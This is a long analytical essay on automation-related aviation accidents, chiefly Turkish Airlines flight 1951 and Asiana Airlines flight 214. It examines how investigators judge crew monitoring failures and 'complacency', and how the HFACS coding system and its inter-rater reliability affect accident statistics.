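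The crew knew something was wrong with an altimeter. A landing gear warning had sounded several times during the descent, and the captain had said "radio altimeter". But they were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which had its own working altimeter, and everything in their manuals suggested that this was enough. No manual or training course for 737 pilots included the fact that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter. Dekker found the same gap at another approved training school. When the safety pilot mentioned the altimeter failure, the captain only said okay. He was probably acting on what Boeing's material had taught him.

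The second stretch begins at 69 seconds, when the speed dropped below 144 knots. The pilots were going through the landing checklist, which required them to look at the flap lever, the landing gear lights, the speed brake lever and the light switches. Turkish Airlines printed the checklist on an A4 card. Dekker sat in the captain's seat of a 737 and found that one of the most natural places to hold the card was in front of the control column, where it covered the airspeed display. The captain may have held it there, but nobody knows. The recorders contained no data about where the pilots looked, whereas investigators of the 2024 Ford crashes had such data for the drivers.

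Dekker's reconstruction explains the first stretch better than the second. In a study he cites by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, pilots did not look at the mode label after 53% of the changes they had made themselves, or after 62% of automatic changes they did not expect. That makes it easy to believe that nobody read "RETARD", or that nobody thought about it. But these figures are about mode labels, not airspeed. Dekker also suggests that pilots notice changes less easily on a moving tape, like the 737-800's airspeed display, than on a round dial. But he then describes a DC-10 with round dials whose crew landed 50 knots too fast in New York in 1984 after its autothrottle failed to reduce speed, so the tape can't be the whole explanation.

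The idea of a non-event also fits the last seconds before the stall warning less well, because the frame around the airspeed changed colour and began to flash at 126 knots. If the airspeed fell steadily from 144 to 107 knots, it lost about 1.5 knots per second and passed 126 knots roughly 12 seconds before the warning. By the time of the warning, the nose was 11 to 12 degrees above the horizon. Dekker replies that a flashing frame can only catch the attention of someone already looking towards the airspeed display. That is a fair point about where to put a warning, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked there.

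Dekker assumes that the crew's actions made sense to them, because they did not want to crash. He and Hollnagel had said that "complacency" was hard to falsify, but this assumption is nearly as hard to falsify, since a patient analyst can find a reason for almost anything. Dekker admits that his explanations can only be plausible and that others may draw different conclusions from the same data. Some of his explanations can be tested, however. If the crew's mistaken belief about the altimeters came from their training, other pilots with the same training should share it, and investigators could ask them.

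A reconstruction can also present a possibility as a fact. None of the pilots mentioned seeing the runway lights, so in his timeline Dekker calls it only "plausible" that the lights came into view during the checklist. But when he later explains why the crew didn't go around, he writes that they "became visual with the runway between 800 and 700 feet". The difference matters because pilots who can see the runway are normally allowed to finish their preparations at 500 feet instead of 1,000. Investigators trying to be fair to the crew need to watch for this as much as those trying to find fault with them.

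### Should the crew have noticed?

The answers to the four questions depend on what the crew should have noticed. For the fault itself, the finding fails at the second question. Signals were present, but the Board and Dekker agree that the pilots could not have understood them. The crew had never learned that the left altimeter was linked to engine thrust, and could hardly have discovered it during an approach.

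Airspeed is different because a pilot can push the thrust levers forward without knowing why it is too low. The low-airspeed signal was present for 24 seconds. The first officer's display was unobstructed as far as anyone knows, and any pilot understands what it means to be 20 or 30 knots too slow. SKYbrary goes further, saying that the instruments and thrust settings were "in full view of all three pilots" from the time they extended the flaps fully. This describes available data in Dekker's sense, and the checklist card may have made it false for the captain. It is harder to say that the low airspeed was unobservable to everyone in the cockpit.

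The third question is whether pilots checking the airspeed at a reasonable rate would have caught the drop. On some 737s a light flashes when the speed is more than 5 knots below the selected value and not recovering, so 5 knots is a fair threshold for a meaningful error. Flight 1951 was losing 1.5 knots per second, which put it beyond this threshold for about 21 seconds before the stall warning. A pilot who checked the airspeed every 20 seconds would have looked at a clearly low reading at least once. A pilot who checked every 30 seconds, at times unrelated to the fault, would have had a 70% chance of doing so.

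Neither Boeing nor the Board specifies how many seconds a crew may go without checking the airspeed. Dekker notes that Boeing's procedures require crews to monitor course, vertical path and speed "always", which is useless as a standard because nobody can look at everything all the time. But a standard that let a whole crew go 20 seconds without checking the airspeed, on final approach and below 800 feet, would be very lax. After the accident, Boeing reminded pilots to monitor their primary flight instruments carefully in both automated and manual flight. Dekker objected that telling crews to "stare harder" at reliable automation contradicts decades of research. He is right that such reminders are unlikely to work, and crews have let the airspeed decay on other approaches, as on Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013. A duty can still be reasonable even if people predictably fail at it, but the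 research should reduce how much anyone relies on that duty to prevent a crash.

The pilots also had time to act. According to the Dutch Safety Board, before the stall warning any of the pilots at the controls could have saved the flight by pressing the go-around button, holding the thrust levers forward, or switching off the autothrottle and flying manually. Even at 460 feet, the correct response would have saved the flight.

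All four answers are yes for airspeed, although the third depends on an unwritten standard. The answers support the Board's finding that the crew failed to monitor the airspeed, but they don't show that the pilots were complacent or idle. Dekker found hardly any conversation unrelated to the flight on the voice recording, and none in its later portions. All three pilots were occupied with the checklist and the cabin rather than the airspeed.

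The rule about going around at 1,000 feet exists partly to prevent this. A crew that has finished its preparations by then can watch the instruments for the rest of the approach. The decision to continue is therefore a better target for criticism than the 24 seconds without a glance at the airspeed, and criticizing it is less prone to hindsight bias. The airline had written the rule before the flight, and the captain knew he was passing 1,000 feet with the checklist unfinished, so his breach of the rule would be clear even if the plane had landed safely.

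Outcome bias may also have affected criticism of the captain, since probably nobody would have criticised him if flight 1951 had landed safely. Dekker points out that many crews finish a late checklist instead of going around, and that almost all of them land safely. He suspects that an unread checklist is the weakest of the cues that should make a crew go around, because the aircraft otherwise seems to be on course and under control. He connects this with research on "plan continuation", in which early signs that a plan is working outweigh later and weaker signs that it is not. SKYbrary reports that after the accident Turkish Airlines began to apply the same height limit in all weather so that it could monitor compliance effectively from flight data. This suggests that the airline had not had a reliable count of how often its crews broke the rule.

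### The crews that caught the fault

After the crash, investigators read data from nine earlier flights on the aircraft's data recorder. On two of them, on February 23 and 24, the autothrottle had gone into the same landing mode too early. Both crews switched off the autothrottle and autopilot and continued safely. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four similar incidents on other flights, all of which landed safely. In its summary, the Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that crews had always managed to deal with such altimeter problems, except in this accident.

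These flights show that the fault was detectable. They also weaken the argument that the accident crew's mistaken picture of the automation led inevitably to the crash. The earlier crews on this aircraft intervened successfully although, as Dekker concedes, there is no evidence that they had worked out what was wrong either. One of their pilots did not even report the problem, because no warning flag had appeared.

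The comparison is imperfect, though. In the four other incidents, according to the Dutch Safety Board, the aircraft was on the glide path and the approach was stabilised. When thrust goes to idle on a stable approach, the speed starts to fall when it should be steady. On flight 1951, the speed was supposed to be falling. Some of the other crews may also have been alert to the fault, because Boeing sent a notice about the accident to all 737 operators on March 4. A fair test would put ordinary crews in a simulator, have them descend to the glide path from above with a checklist still to read, and count how many noticed the airspeed in time. Without such a test, nobody can say whether most crews would have done better.

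People also underestimated false radio heights because earlier flights with them had ended safely. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 in 1,143 flights, or about one for every eight flights. Pilots reported only a few. Some readings were outside the displays' range, and others had no noticeable effect. A captain at Turkish Airlines could reasonably have regarded the −8 on the screen as a familiar nuisance, even though it looks like a warning to someone reviewing the crash.

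### Whether Boeing should have noticed

The Dutch Safety Board also held that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004 and told pilots about it. In June of that year, a Boeing safety panel discussed two flights from 2003 on which false heights of −7 and −8 feet had triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem. It considered the fault very unlikely below 500 feet and thought that pilots had enough warnings to intervene.

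This judgement may also reflect hindsight. Boeing received about 13,000 reports a year on this family of 737s. The Board's table shows that the fleet flew about 44 million hours from 1999 to 2008, with seven reported cases of a false height triggering the landing mode. None ended in a crash. An engineer who judged the risk very low in 2004 was not foolish, and underreporting by pilots made it look even lower.

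Yet the finding against Boeing is stronger than a finding that the crew should have understood the fault. Boeing's engineers had seen the signal and knew what it meant, and the company had almost five years to send pilots a bulletin about it. The crew had 24 seconds to notice the airspeed. In January 2004 Boeing had added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling them not to use the autothrottle for an approach if its radio altimeter was already broken. It did not add an equivalent warning to the manuals that pilots use in flight. Boeing later argued that a checklist for the fault would have been impractical, because no alert would have told the crew when to use it. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but said that an ordinary bulletin to pilots would have been enough.

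In January 2020 the New York Times reported that the Board had never published Dekker's study and had changed its own report after comments from an American team that included Boeing. The Board replied that it did not usually publish such expert studies and had made the decision itself. The published report still contains the criticism of Boeing's 2004 decision, and much of its section on what the crew could have known closely follows Dekker. But it leaves out his broader argument that asking pilots to monitor reliable automation more closely is a poor safeguard against a single faulty sensor.

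## Asiana Airlines flight 214, 2013

On the clear morning of July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. As on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the engines were at idle and the pilots reacted too late to the falling airspeed. Unlike on the Turkish flight, nothing on the aircraft had failed. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but the pilot flying had expected it to behave differently.

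That pilot was an Airbus A320 captain with almost 10,000 flying hours, but only about 33 in the 777, for which he was retraining. The instructor beside him had more than 3,200 hours in the 777 and was instructing for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a third seat.

### How the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed

The runway's glide path signal was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, helped by four lights beside the runway that turn from white to red as an aircraft sinks too low. The trainee had never done this in a 777 outside a simulator. Five nautical miles out, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The next steps come from the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) and from the long extracts of the same report in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*:

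1. The trainee had set 3,000 feet on the control panel, the height to climb to if the crew had to go around. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet.
2. To descend faster, he selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected height. That height was above him, so the autothrottle added thrust for a climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
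4. Because he had overridden the autothrottle in this mode, it switched to "HOLD", in which it leaves the levers wherever they are.

The autothrottle was still on but no longer controlled the speed. The word "HOLD" appeared at the top of the pilots' displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it. Switching off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have restored speed control, but only the trainee's was switched off.

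The 777 also had a protection known as "wake-up". If a pilot had switched the autothrottle off and the speed fell too low, the autothrottle would switch itself back on and add thrust, but wake-up did not work in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board at the time, later wrote for Informa Markets that the trainee had seen a demonstration of wake-up in the simulator and was "astonished" by it. His training did not cover the HOLD exception.

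The target landing speed was 137 knots. The table combines the NTSB's flight data with the cockpit voice transcript in Gregor's *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (2013).

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | – | – | The thrust levers reach idle and the autothrottle goes into HOLD. |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. |
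| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed is on target, but the engines are still at idle. |
| 27 | about 340 | 132 | The speed drops more than 5 knots below the target. |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four runway lights are red. |
| 16 | just under 200 | – | The instructor says, in Korean, "it's low". |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | A low-speed alert sounds. |
| 7 | about 90 | 110 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward. |
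| 4 | about 40 | 103 | The stall warning shakes the control columns. |
| 0 | – | 106 | The aircraft hits the seawall. |

According to the NTSB, the airplane would probably have cleared the seawall if the crew had begun a go-around 11 seconds before impact. The low-speed alert sounded at that moment, so the crew would have had to respond instantly. Boeing had designed the alert for cruising flight, where a pilot has thousands of feet to recover.

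### Crew, manufacturer and airline

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four things the pilots did or failed to do. They mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally turned off the speed control, the crew's monitoring of airspeed was "inadequate", and they delayed the go-around after becoming aware that they were too low and too slow. William Bramble, who investigated human performance for the NTSB, explained in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) that investigators wrote the statement as a chronological list of deficiencies in human performance because they thought this would spread the lessons best. A list limited to human performance excludes problems with a design or a manual.

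The NTSB's five contributing factors include failings by Boeing and Asiana. One is the complexity of the autothrottle and related systems, which the NTSB found "inadequately described in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's pilot training". Another is the trainee's poor preparation for visual approaches, which also points to Asiana. The other three are nonstandard communication among the crew, weak supervision by the instructor, and crew fatigue. The weak supervision was partly due to the airline, since Asiana had never had an experienced instructor watch this one supervise a trainee in flight.

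Boeing and Asiana had both sent the NTSB their conclusions beforehand, which GeekWire quotes. Boeing wrote that all the aircraft's systems had worked as expected and "did not contribute to the accident". A spokesman told Claims Journal (2014) that the crew was solely at fault. Asiana accepted that its pilots had not kept a safe speed, but also blamed inconsistent automation logic, the late alert and air traffic control's demands on the crew. It pointed out that a test pilot who lost a lot of speed while recreating the approach had also been confused, and had thought the autothrottle "was not working right". Asiana had an obvious interest in choosing that example, but a test pilot who knows what he is testing should be harder to surprise than a tired trainee.

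Investigators found that if the autothrottle's wake-up function had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident". Sumwalt proposed that the NTSB's board recommend that Boeing redesign the function, but he lost the vote three to one. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB instead asked the US aviation regulator to require better training and to review the design. Sumwalt writes that Boeing changed the logic a few years later, so the autothrottle now also wakes up in HOLD.

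### What the pilots thought the automation was doing

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working" and would resume controlling the speed once he released the levers. A pilot has a motive to say this after a crash, but the NTSB checked his belief against what his colleagues believed. Dekker's explanation of the flight 1951 crew's beliefs needed the same kind of test.

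Investigators asked four Asiana instructors what the autothrottle would do after a pilot overrode it in this way. Two answered correctly, one was wrong and one did not know. When asked in which conditions it would not protect against low speed, the chief pilot and three training captains correctly named HOLD, though one of those captains had learned this only after the accident. Another training captain answered incorrectly. These people taught or managed other pilots, and they were answering after a crash that gave them good reason to look it up. According to FlightGlobal, Sumwalt also found that a test pilot for the US regulator, flying the 787 with its similar system, did not understand the feature.

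There is some evidence against the trainee. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, told Rosenkrans that a ground instructor remembered warning a class that included the trainee. But the instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", which suggests a rare malfunction rather than something that happens whenever a pilot overrides the levers in this mode. AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014) reports that Cox also noted that Boeing's widebody aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s. That long record shows that pilots usually coped with the logic, but not how many understood it.

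The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". In a passage that Sumwalt quotes, it cited the research on complacency and competing tasks, and concluded that the crew's monitoring "appears to fit this pattern". It does fit, but a pilot who has been misinformed about a system will check the airspeed as rarely as a complacent one. The interviews better support misinformation, at least as a large part of the explanation. Albright, a pilot, also doubts that overreliance was the problem. He thinks the crew lacked practice in visual approaches and did not understand the automation in detail.

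### Applying the four questions

Both pilots had the airspeed in front of them and could understand it. The instructor recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and immediately thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. The pilots' false belief that the autothrottle was controlling their speed gave them less reason to look at the airspeed, but didn't make it hard to read.

It is harder to tell whether the pilots checked the airspeed often enough. The speed was more than 5 knots low from 27 seconds before impact, and a go-around would have worked until 11 seconds before, so they had 16 seconds to notice. A pilot who checked every 30 seconds, at times unrelated to the loss of speed, would have had a 53% chance of checking within those 16 seconds. If two pilots did this independently, the chance that at least one would check in time would be 78%. But these pilots' checks were not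 independent, because both thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed.

Checking the airspeed earlier might have misled the pilots. If the speed fell steadily, it was within 5 knots of the target for about 15 seconds around the 500-foot point, and a pilot who looked then would have seen a normal reading.

The NTSB found that the trainee had not monitored the airspeed for at least 24 seconds and the instructor for at least 17. As on flight 1951, no recorder captured where the pilots looked. The 24 seconds match the time from 500 feet to the low-speed alert, and the 17 seconds match the time from 500 feet to 200 feet, where the instructor said he noticed the low speed. For about half of those 17 seconds, the speed was within 5 knots of the target. If the instructor did check the speed at 500 feet and again at 200, he went 17 seconds between checks and noticed the problem about seven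 seconds before the alert. In that case, the finding of inadequate monitoring is much weaker for him than for the trainee.

Defenders of the finding can answer that monitoring was the instructor's whole job, and that Asiana's rules required a go-around once the speed was more than 5 knots low. A limit that tight is useless unless someone checks the speed every few seconds. Pilots must also watch for autothrottle failures, so even a pilot who wrongly believed that the autothrottle always controlled the speed had a reason to check the speed. This seems to describe the duty correctly, although Bramble himself said that such lapses are hard to eliminate through practice and training.

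The delayed go-around is the better-supported criticism of the instructor. He recalled seeing the low speed about 18 seconds before impact but did not add thrust until 7 seconds before. His remark "it's low" could have referred to the speed or the height. The trainee apparently took it to mean height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). Each pilot also thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around, possibly because Asiana's policies were inconsistent.

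Even this criticism depends partly on memory. The flight data show that the speed was about 120 knots at 200 feet, but not that the instructor saw it. The observer also remembered noticing the low speed at about 200 feet, 5 or 10 seconds before impact, but the aircraft passed 200 feet 18 seconds before impact. If he was right about the time but wrong about the height, he noticed too late. The instructor's recorded remark makes his account more credible, though he may have been looking at the red lights instead of the airspeed.

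The crew had also broken Asiana's rule requiring a go-around if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. They were descending too fast with the engines at idle. The NTSB says they should have gone around, but adds that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. As with the 1,000-foot rule on flight 1951, pointing out the breach requires no hindsight. But it would be wrong to treat this crew as unusually reckless for continuing, because almost every crew in that position does the same.

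### Monitoring failures across many accidents

Cox told the board that he had counted 20 to 30 errors in the last 14 miles of the flight. That number means little without a count made the same way on approaches that ended safely. Studies of accidents lack the same comparison on a larger scale.

The best-known count of monitoring failures is in the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB identified 302 errors and classed 70 of them (23%) as failures of monitoring or challenging, meaning that one crew member did not catch or question another's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In some cases investigators could not tell whether a pilot had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet, and this distinction also matters for the instructor on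 flight 214. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* (Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues) cites a similar result from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which reviewed 24 accidents in which crews flew towards terrain and found that in half of them the crew "did not monitor properly".

The NTSB chose accidents in which the crew had played a part, and when a colleague catches a pilot's mistake in time, there is usually no accident to study. This choice of cases almost guarantees a high share of uncaught mistakes, so the 84% does not mean that monitoring was unusually poor on those flights.

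Suppose, as an invented example, that crews fly 10 million approaches, and on 40% of them nobody looks at the airspeed for 20 seconds near the ground. On ten approaches, the autothrottle stops controlling the speed without warning, and the aircraft crashes if nobody is looking. On average, four will crash. Investigators will find a monitoring failure in every crash, and they will be right that a look at the airspeed would have prevented it. But on about four million other approaches, crews left the same gap and landed safely, so the crews that crashed were no less attentive than a large share of their colleagues.

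Now suppose only 1% of crews leave such a gap, and the autothrottle stops controlling the speed on 400 approaches instead of ten. There will again be about four crashes, all with a monitoring failure, but this time the crews were unusually inattentive. The accident reports could be identical in both cases. They can support a recommendation to check the airspeed more often, but an investigator needs data from safe flights to tell whether a particular crew did worse than others.

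Incident reports help a little because they include flights that did not crash, but they cover only events that somebody thought were worth reporting. Routine flight data can show how often crews continue an unstable approach, but not how often they look at the airspeed.

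## Coding complacency in accident databases

Safety agencies that want to compare accidents have to sort the causes into categories. The US armed forces do this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a set of standard codes for what people did and why. Until 2022, one of the codes was "complacency". Once an investigator has chosen a code, analysts can count it across hundreds of accidents without rereading the evidence.

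### From the cockpit to the organisation

HFACS grew out of the work of the British psychologist James Reason. In 1990 he distinguished active failures, the errors people make just before an accident, from latent failures, which can exist in an organisation for years before they do harm. He later called these latent conditions. A pilot's failure to look at the airspeed is active, while his airline's failure to teach him when the autothrottle stops controlling the speed is latent. People often draw Reason's model as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

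Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, objected that the model never defined the holes. To do so, they drew on more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and sorted the causes into four levels:

1. Unsafe acts are the operator's own errors and violations.
2. Preconditions, such as fatigue or poor communication, make unsafe acts more likely.
3. Unsafe supervision includes, for example, sending two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night.
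4. Organisational influences include budgets, procedures and culture.

Most investigators had concentrated on the first level. Shappell and Wiegmann wanted them to work backwards from the accident and look "beyond the cockpit".

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* put complacency at the second level, under "adverse mental states", as one of several "pernicious attitudes" alongside overconfidence. It did not define complacency, as the safety specialist Gareth Lock has pointed out, according to Aerossurance's *Complacency*. The other categories at this level also concerned the operators' own condition or practices. An investigator who thought that a confusing display had misled a pilot could blame the organisation's choice of equipment at the fourth level, but had no category for the display itself. A later slide presentation with the same title, by Shappell (2005),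 includes one, the "technological environment".

*HFACS Reading Assignement*, a Canadian air force tutorial, lists complacency among the latent failures that investigators should look for after identifying the operator's error. An investigator who follows it can write "complacency" and believe he has looked beyond the operator, when he has only described the operator's state of mind.

### The definition and its neighbours

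In 2005 the US armed services agreed to use a common version of HFACS with 147 narrower codes, known as nanocodes. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Version 7.0* later applied the code for complacency, PC208, to anyone inattentive to risks who had a "false sense of security", did not know about a hazard or ignored it. The definition therefore covers both people who ignored a hazard they knew about and people who may never have had the information. The Asiana trainee who didn't know that the autothrottle could stop controlling his speed would fit it, although his training had left this out. A sense of security is also easiest to call false in hindsight, since almost everyone who has an accident felt safer than they were.

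The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (May 2022) has no separate code for complacency. A working group merged it with inattention because the two are "closely related", according to a summary of changes in the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*. The following codes from version 8.0 could all fit an operator who missed an automation failure.

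| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| PC101 Inattention | The operator was not alert enough to act on available information, perhaps because of boredom, over-reliance on automation or a false sense of security. |
| PC106 Distraction | Something interrupted or redirected the operator's attention. |
| PC110 Change blindness | The operator's expectations hid a change that would be easy to see once someone pointed it out. |
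| PC206 Overconfidence | The operator overestimated people or equipment by more than a reasonable person would have. |
| PE202 Instruments and warnings | A display or warning worked badly, or frequent alarms had taught people to disregard it. |
| PE205 Automated system | The design or logic of the automation made the operator perform worse. |

To record overconfidence, investigators need "strong evidence" that the person fell short of a reasonable person's judgement, but to record inattention they need only the general evidence that every code requires. An investigator who cannot show that an operator was unreasonably confident in a machine can therefore record inattention due to over-reliance on it. The choice between inattention and change blindness depends on whether the investigator "believes" that a limit on human perception was involved.

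Version 8.0 was also meant to sound less accusing. Sluss (2024), a US Air Force safety official, explains in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* that "emotion-laden language" was edited to direct attention to faults in the system. For example, "violations" became "known deviations". But the word "complacency" still appears in the guide's section on supervisors, who are responsible for preventing it.

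### One fuel spill, coded twice

Suppose a sergeant at an air base oversees a system that fills a fuel tank and should stop automatically at 95% full. A sensor fault switches the system to manual. A small label on her screen changes from "AUTO" to "MAN", but no alarm sounds. The system has worked on all 400 of her previous transfers, so she is filling in the delivery form. Four minutes later the tank overflows. Two investigators agree on all these facts but code the accident differently.

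| | Coded as complacency | Coded as an interface fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Breakdown in visual scan (AE105) | Breakdown in visual scan (AE105) |
| Precondition | Inattention (PC101), which now includes complacency | Automated system (PE205) and change blindness (PC110) |
| Higher level | Ineffective supervisory oversight (SI001) | Purchase of poorly designed equipment (OR004) |
| Recommendations | Retrain the sergeant, tell operators to check the tank every minute, and have supervisors make spot checks. | Add an alarm and an independent cut-off valve, and inspect the same system at other bases. |

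The second investigator needs the change blindness code because the guide requires at least one condition of the individual for every unsafe act, even if the main problem was the design. Choosing the automation code also requires him to consider which organisational codes apply and to report the hazard to the agency that supplies the equipment. The first investigator should normally pair inattention with another code, but a supervisory one is enough, so her investigation can end at the base while other bases keep using the same screen.

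Investigators can use both sets of codes, but the guide advises them to consider which codes best support the corrective actions they need and to be willing to drop contentious ones. The first piece of advice lets the preferred remedy influence the diagnosis. The second favours codes based on undisputed facts, in this case that the sergeant was looking at a form.

To help determine whether the interface was at fault, the investigators could have ten other operators do the same paperwork at the same screen, change the label, and count how many notice within four minutes. If nine notice, the case against the interface is weak, but if only two do, a recommendation to pay more attention will probably not prevent the next spill.

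### How far coders agree

A code is of little use for comparing accidents if different people apply it differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. For example, if two coders each find complacency in 20 of the same 100 reports, but only 10 of those reports are the same, they agree on 80% of the reports overall, and kappa is about 0.38.

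| | Second coder finds complacency | Second coder does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder finds complacency | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder does not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If two coders each find complacency in 20 of 100 reports and agree on 80 of the reports, their raw agreement is 80%. If each had picked 20 reports at random, they would both have found complacency in about 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) and both rejected it in about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100), for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), which is about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement is high here mainly because most reports do not involve complacency and both coders can see that. When one coder does find complacency, the other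 agrees only half the time.

O'Connor (2008) found this pattern among US naval aviators in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* system. His 123 participants were training as safety officers and had two hours of practice with an early version of the military codes. Of the 65 who coded a helicopter accident, 80% chose complacency and 86% overconfidence. O'Connor measured agreement not with kappa but with a statistic that compares the spread of answers with that of random answers. Complacency scored 0.35 and overconfidence 0.52, both below the 0.6 that he took as substantial agreement.

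That threshold is strict. For a yes-or-no code, about 89% of coders must give the same answer, so an 80% majority would fall short despite substantial agreement. Across the helicopter accident and a second accident involving an aeroplane, there were 17 instances of at least half the coders choosing a particular code, and none reached the threshold. Most of the codes that the majority rejected did reach it, so the aviators agreed more about what had not happened than about what had.

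For the helicopter accident, 80% of the aviators chose complacency, but only 28% chose inattention. Two experts who coded the accident together chose both, along with overconfidence. Most aviators evidently did not treat complacency and inattention as interchangeable, yet version 8.0 combines them into one code. Merging codes should improve agreement, and the working group gave this as a reason for merging two other codes that had caused "spirited debate". But merging improves agreement by removing a choice, so the database holds less information about what the investigators thought.

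In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen and the developers of HFACS, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. In a letter to the journal, Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, replied that the review had relied on overall scores inflated by codes that plainly did not apply. By his count, five of the six studies that set out to test agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. Shappell answered that Burnham was mostly criticising the military's nanocodes, which "are not HFACS" but additions to its 19 broad categories.

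Other studies partly support each of them. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen, Shappell, Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) had 125 trained safety professionals sort 95 causal factors from real accidents into the 19 categories, and concluded that the system was reliable. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann, Shappell and colleagues report that three trained analysts reached a kappa of about 0.64. However, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study in military air traffic control, found low agreement even on the broad categories, among both controllers and human factors specialists, so nanocodes cannot be the whole problem.

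Coders who are given a causal factor, as they were in the study by Ergai and colleagues, have an easier job than investigators. If the factor is pilot complacency, they only have to classify it correctly. Someone else has already judged the pilot complacent, and hindsight matters most in that judgment. The effects of training may also fade. In *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018), three instructor pilots coded 347 reports on serious Air Force accidents. Their agreement was 72% at the end of training but only 53% on a later random sample of the reports.

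Kappa measures agreement between coders beyond what chance would produce, so it cannot detect a bias that all the coders share. Two coders who know that a tank overflowed may both call the operator complacent because of that outcome, and their agreement would not show that she was complacent.

### Counting complacency

The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch used its own categories to classify accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005. According to Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most frequent factor and appeared in 75% of them. Aerossurance warns that investigators may have used it as a "convenient label". The Branch also analysed incidents from 2015 and found that in more than half, site conditions had changed from those in the safety plan, which suggests a problem with planning as well as attitudes.

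The complacency label does seem to fit some cases. In May 2015 a team working near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back along a line that was open to trains. They could have had the trains stopped, but didn't because they had walked back safely earlier that day. They all agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. But the earlier walk was just as risky, and it would not have entered the figures if the second had also gone well.

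The wording of HFACS creates the same imbalance. In version 8.0, the definitions of most errors require that the error "resulted in the near-miss or mishap". Even if the sergeant filled in forms during all 400 earlier transfers, investigators had nothing to code for any of them. The military has also coded minor accidents less thoroughly. Version 7.0 made nanocodes optional for the less serious classes, and in October 2015 the Air Force stopped coding minor ground accidents because, according to Burnham, the codes were unreliable. That was sensible, but it worsens the selection problem already seen in studies of monitoring failures, because the missing cases are those with mild outcomes. Version 8.0 calls for the same rigour with near misses as with the worst accidents.

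Coders also tend to choose codes about the operator. Of the 17 majority choices in O'Connor's study, 13 concerned the crew's acts, mental states or teamwork, and four concerned supervision or the organisation. Inexperience may be part of the reason. For the aeroplane accident, the experts chose seven codes about supervision or the organisation, and four of these were each chosen by fewer than a quarter of the aviators. The list of codes may also have contributed, since 71 of the 147 described an operator's acts or condition and 39 described supervision or the organisation. In version 8.0, the numbers are much closer, at 40 and 37.

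Totals can also hide disagreement. In the kappa example, both coders would report that complacency played a part in 20% of accidents, but only half of the accidents that one coder counted were also counted by the other. A reader who saw only the percentage might take it for a measurement, although it is a count of judgements made after the outcome was known.

Such figures can also influence later investigations, because investigators who see complacency ranked as the top cause will expect to find it. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, quote Erik Hollnagel's phrase for this, "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". They add that people tend to attribute other people's mistakes to character and to underrate the circumstances, which would incline investigators to code accidents as complacency even if they had not seen the figures.

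Trends are easier to defend than totals because, if investigators overuse a code to the same extent every year, a fall from 30% to 20% is still informative. The comparison is valid only if the definitions and the mix of accidents stay the same. When a service adopts version 8.0, its complacency count will drop to zero and its inattention count will probably rise, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

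### How far up to look

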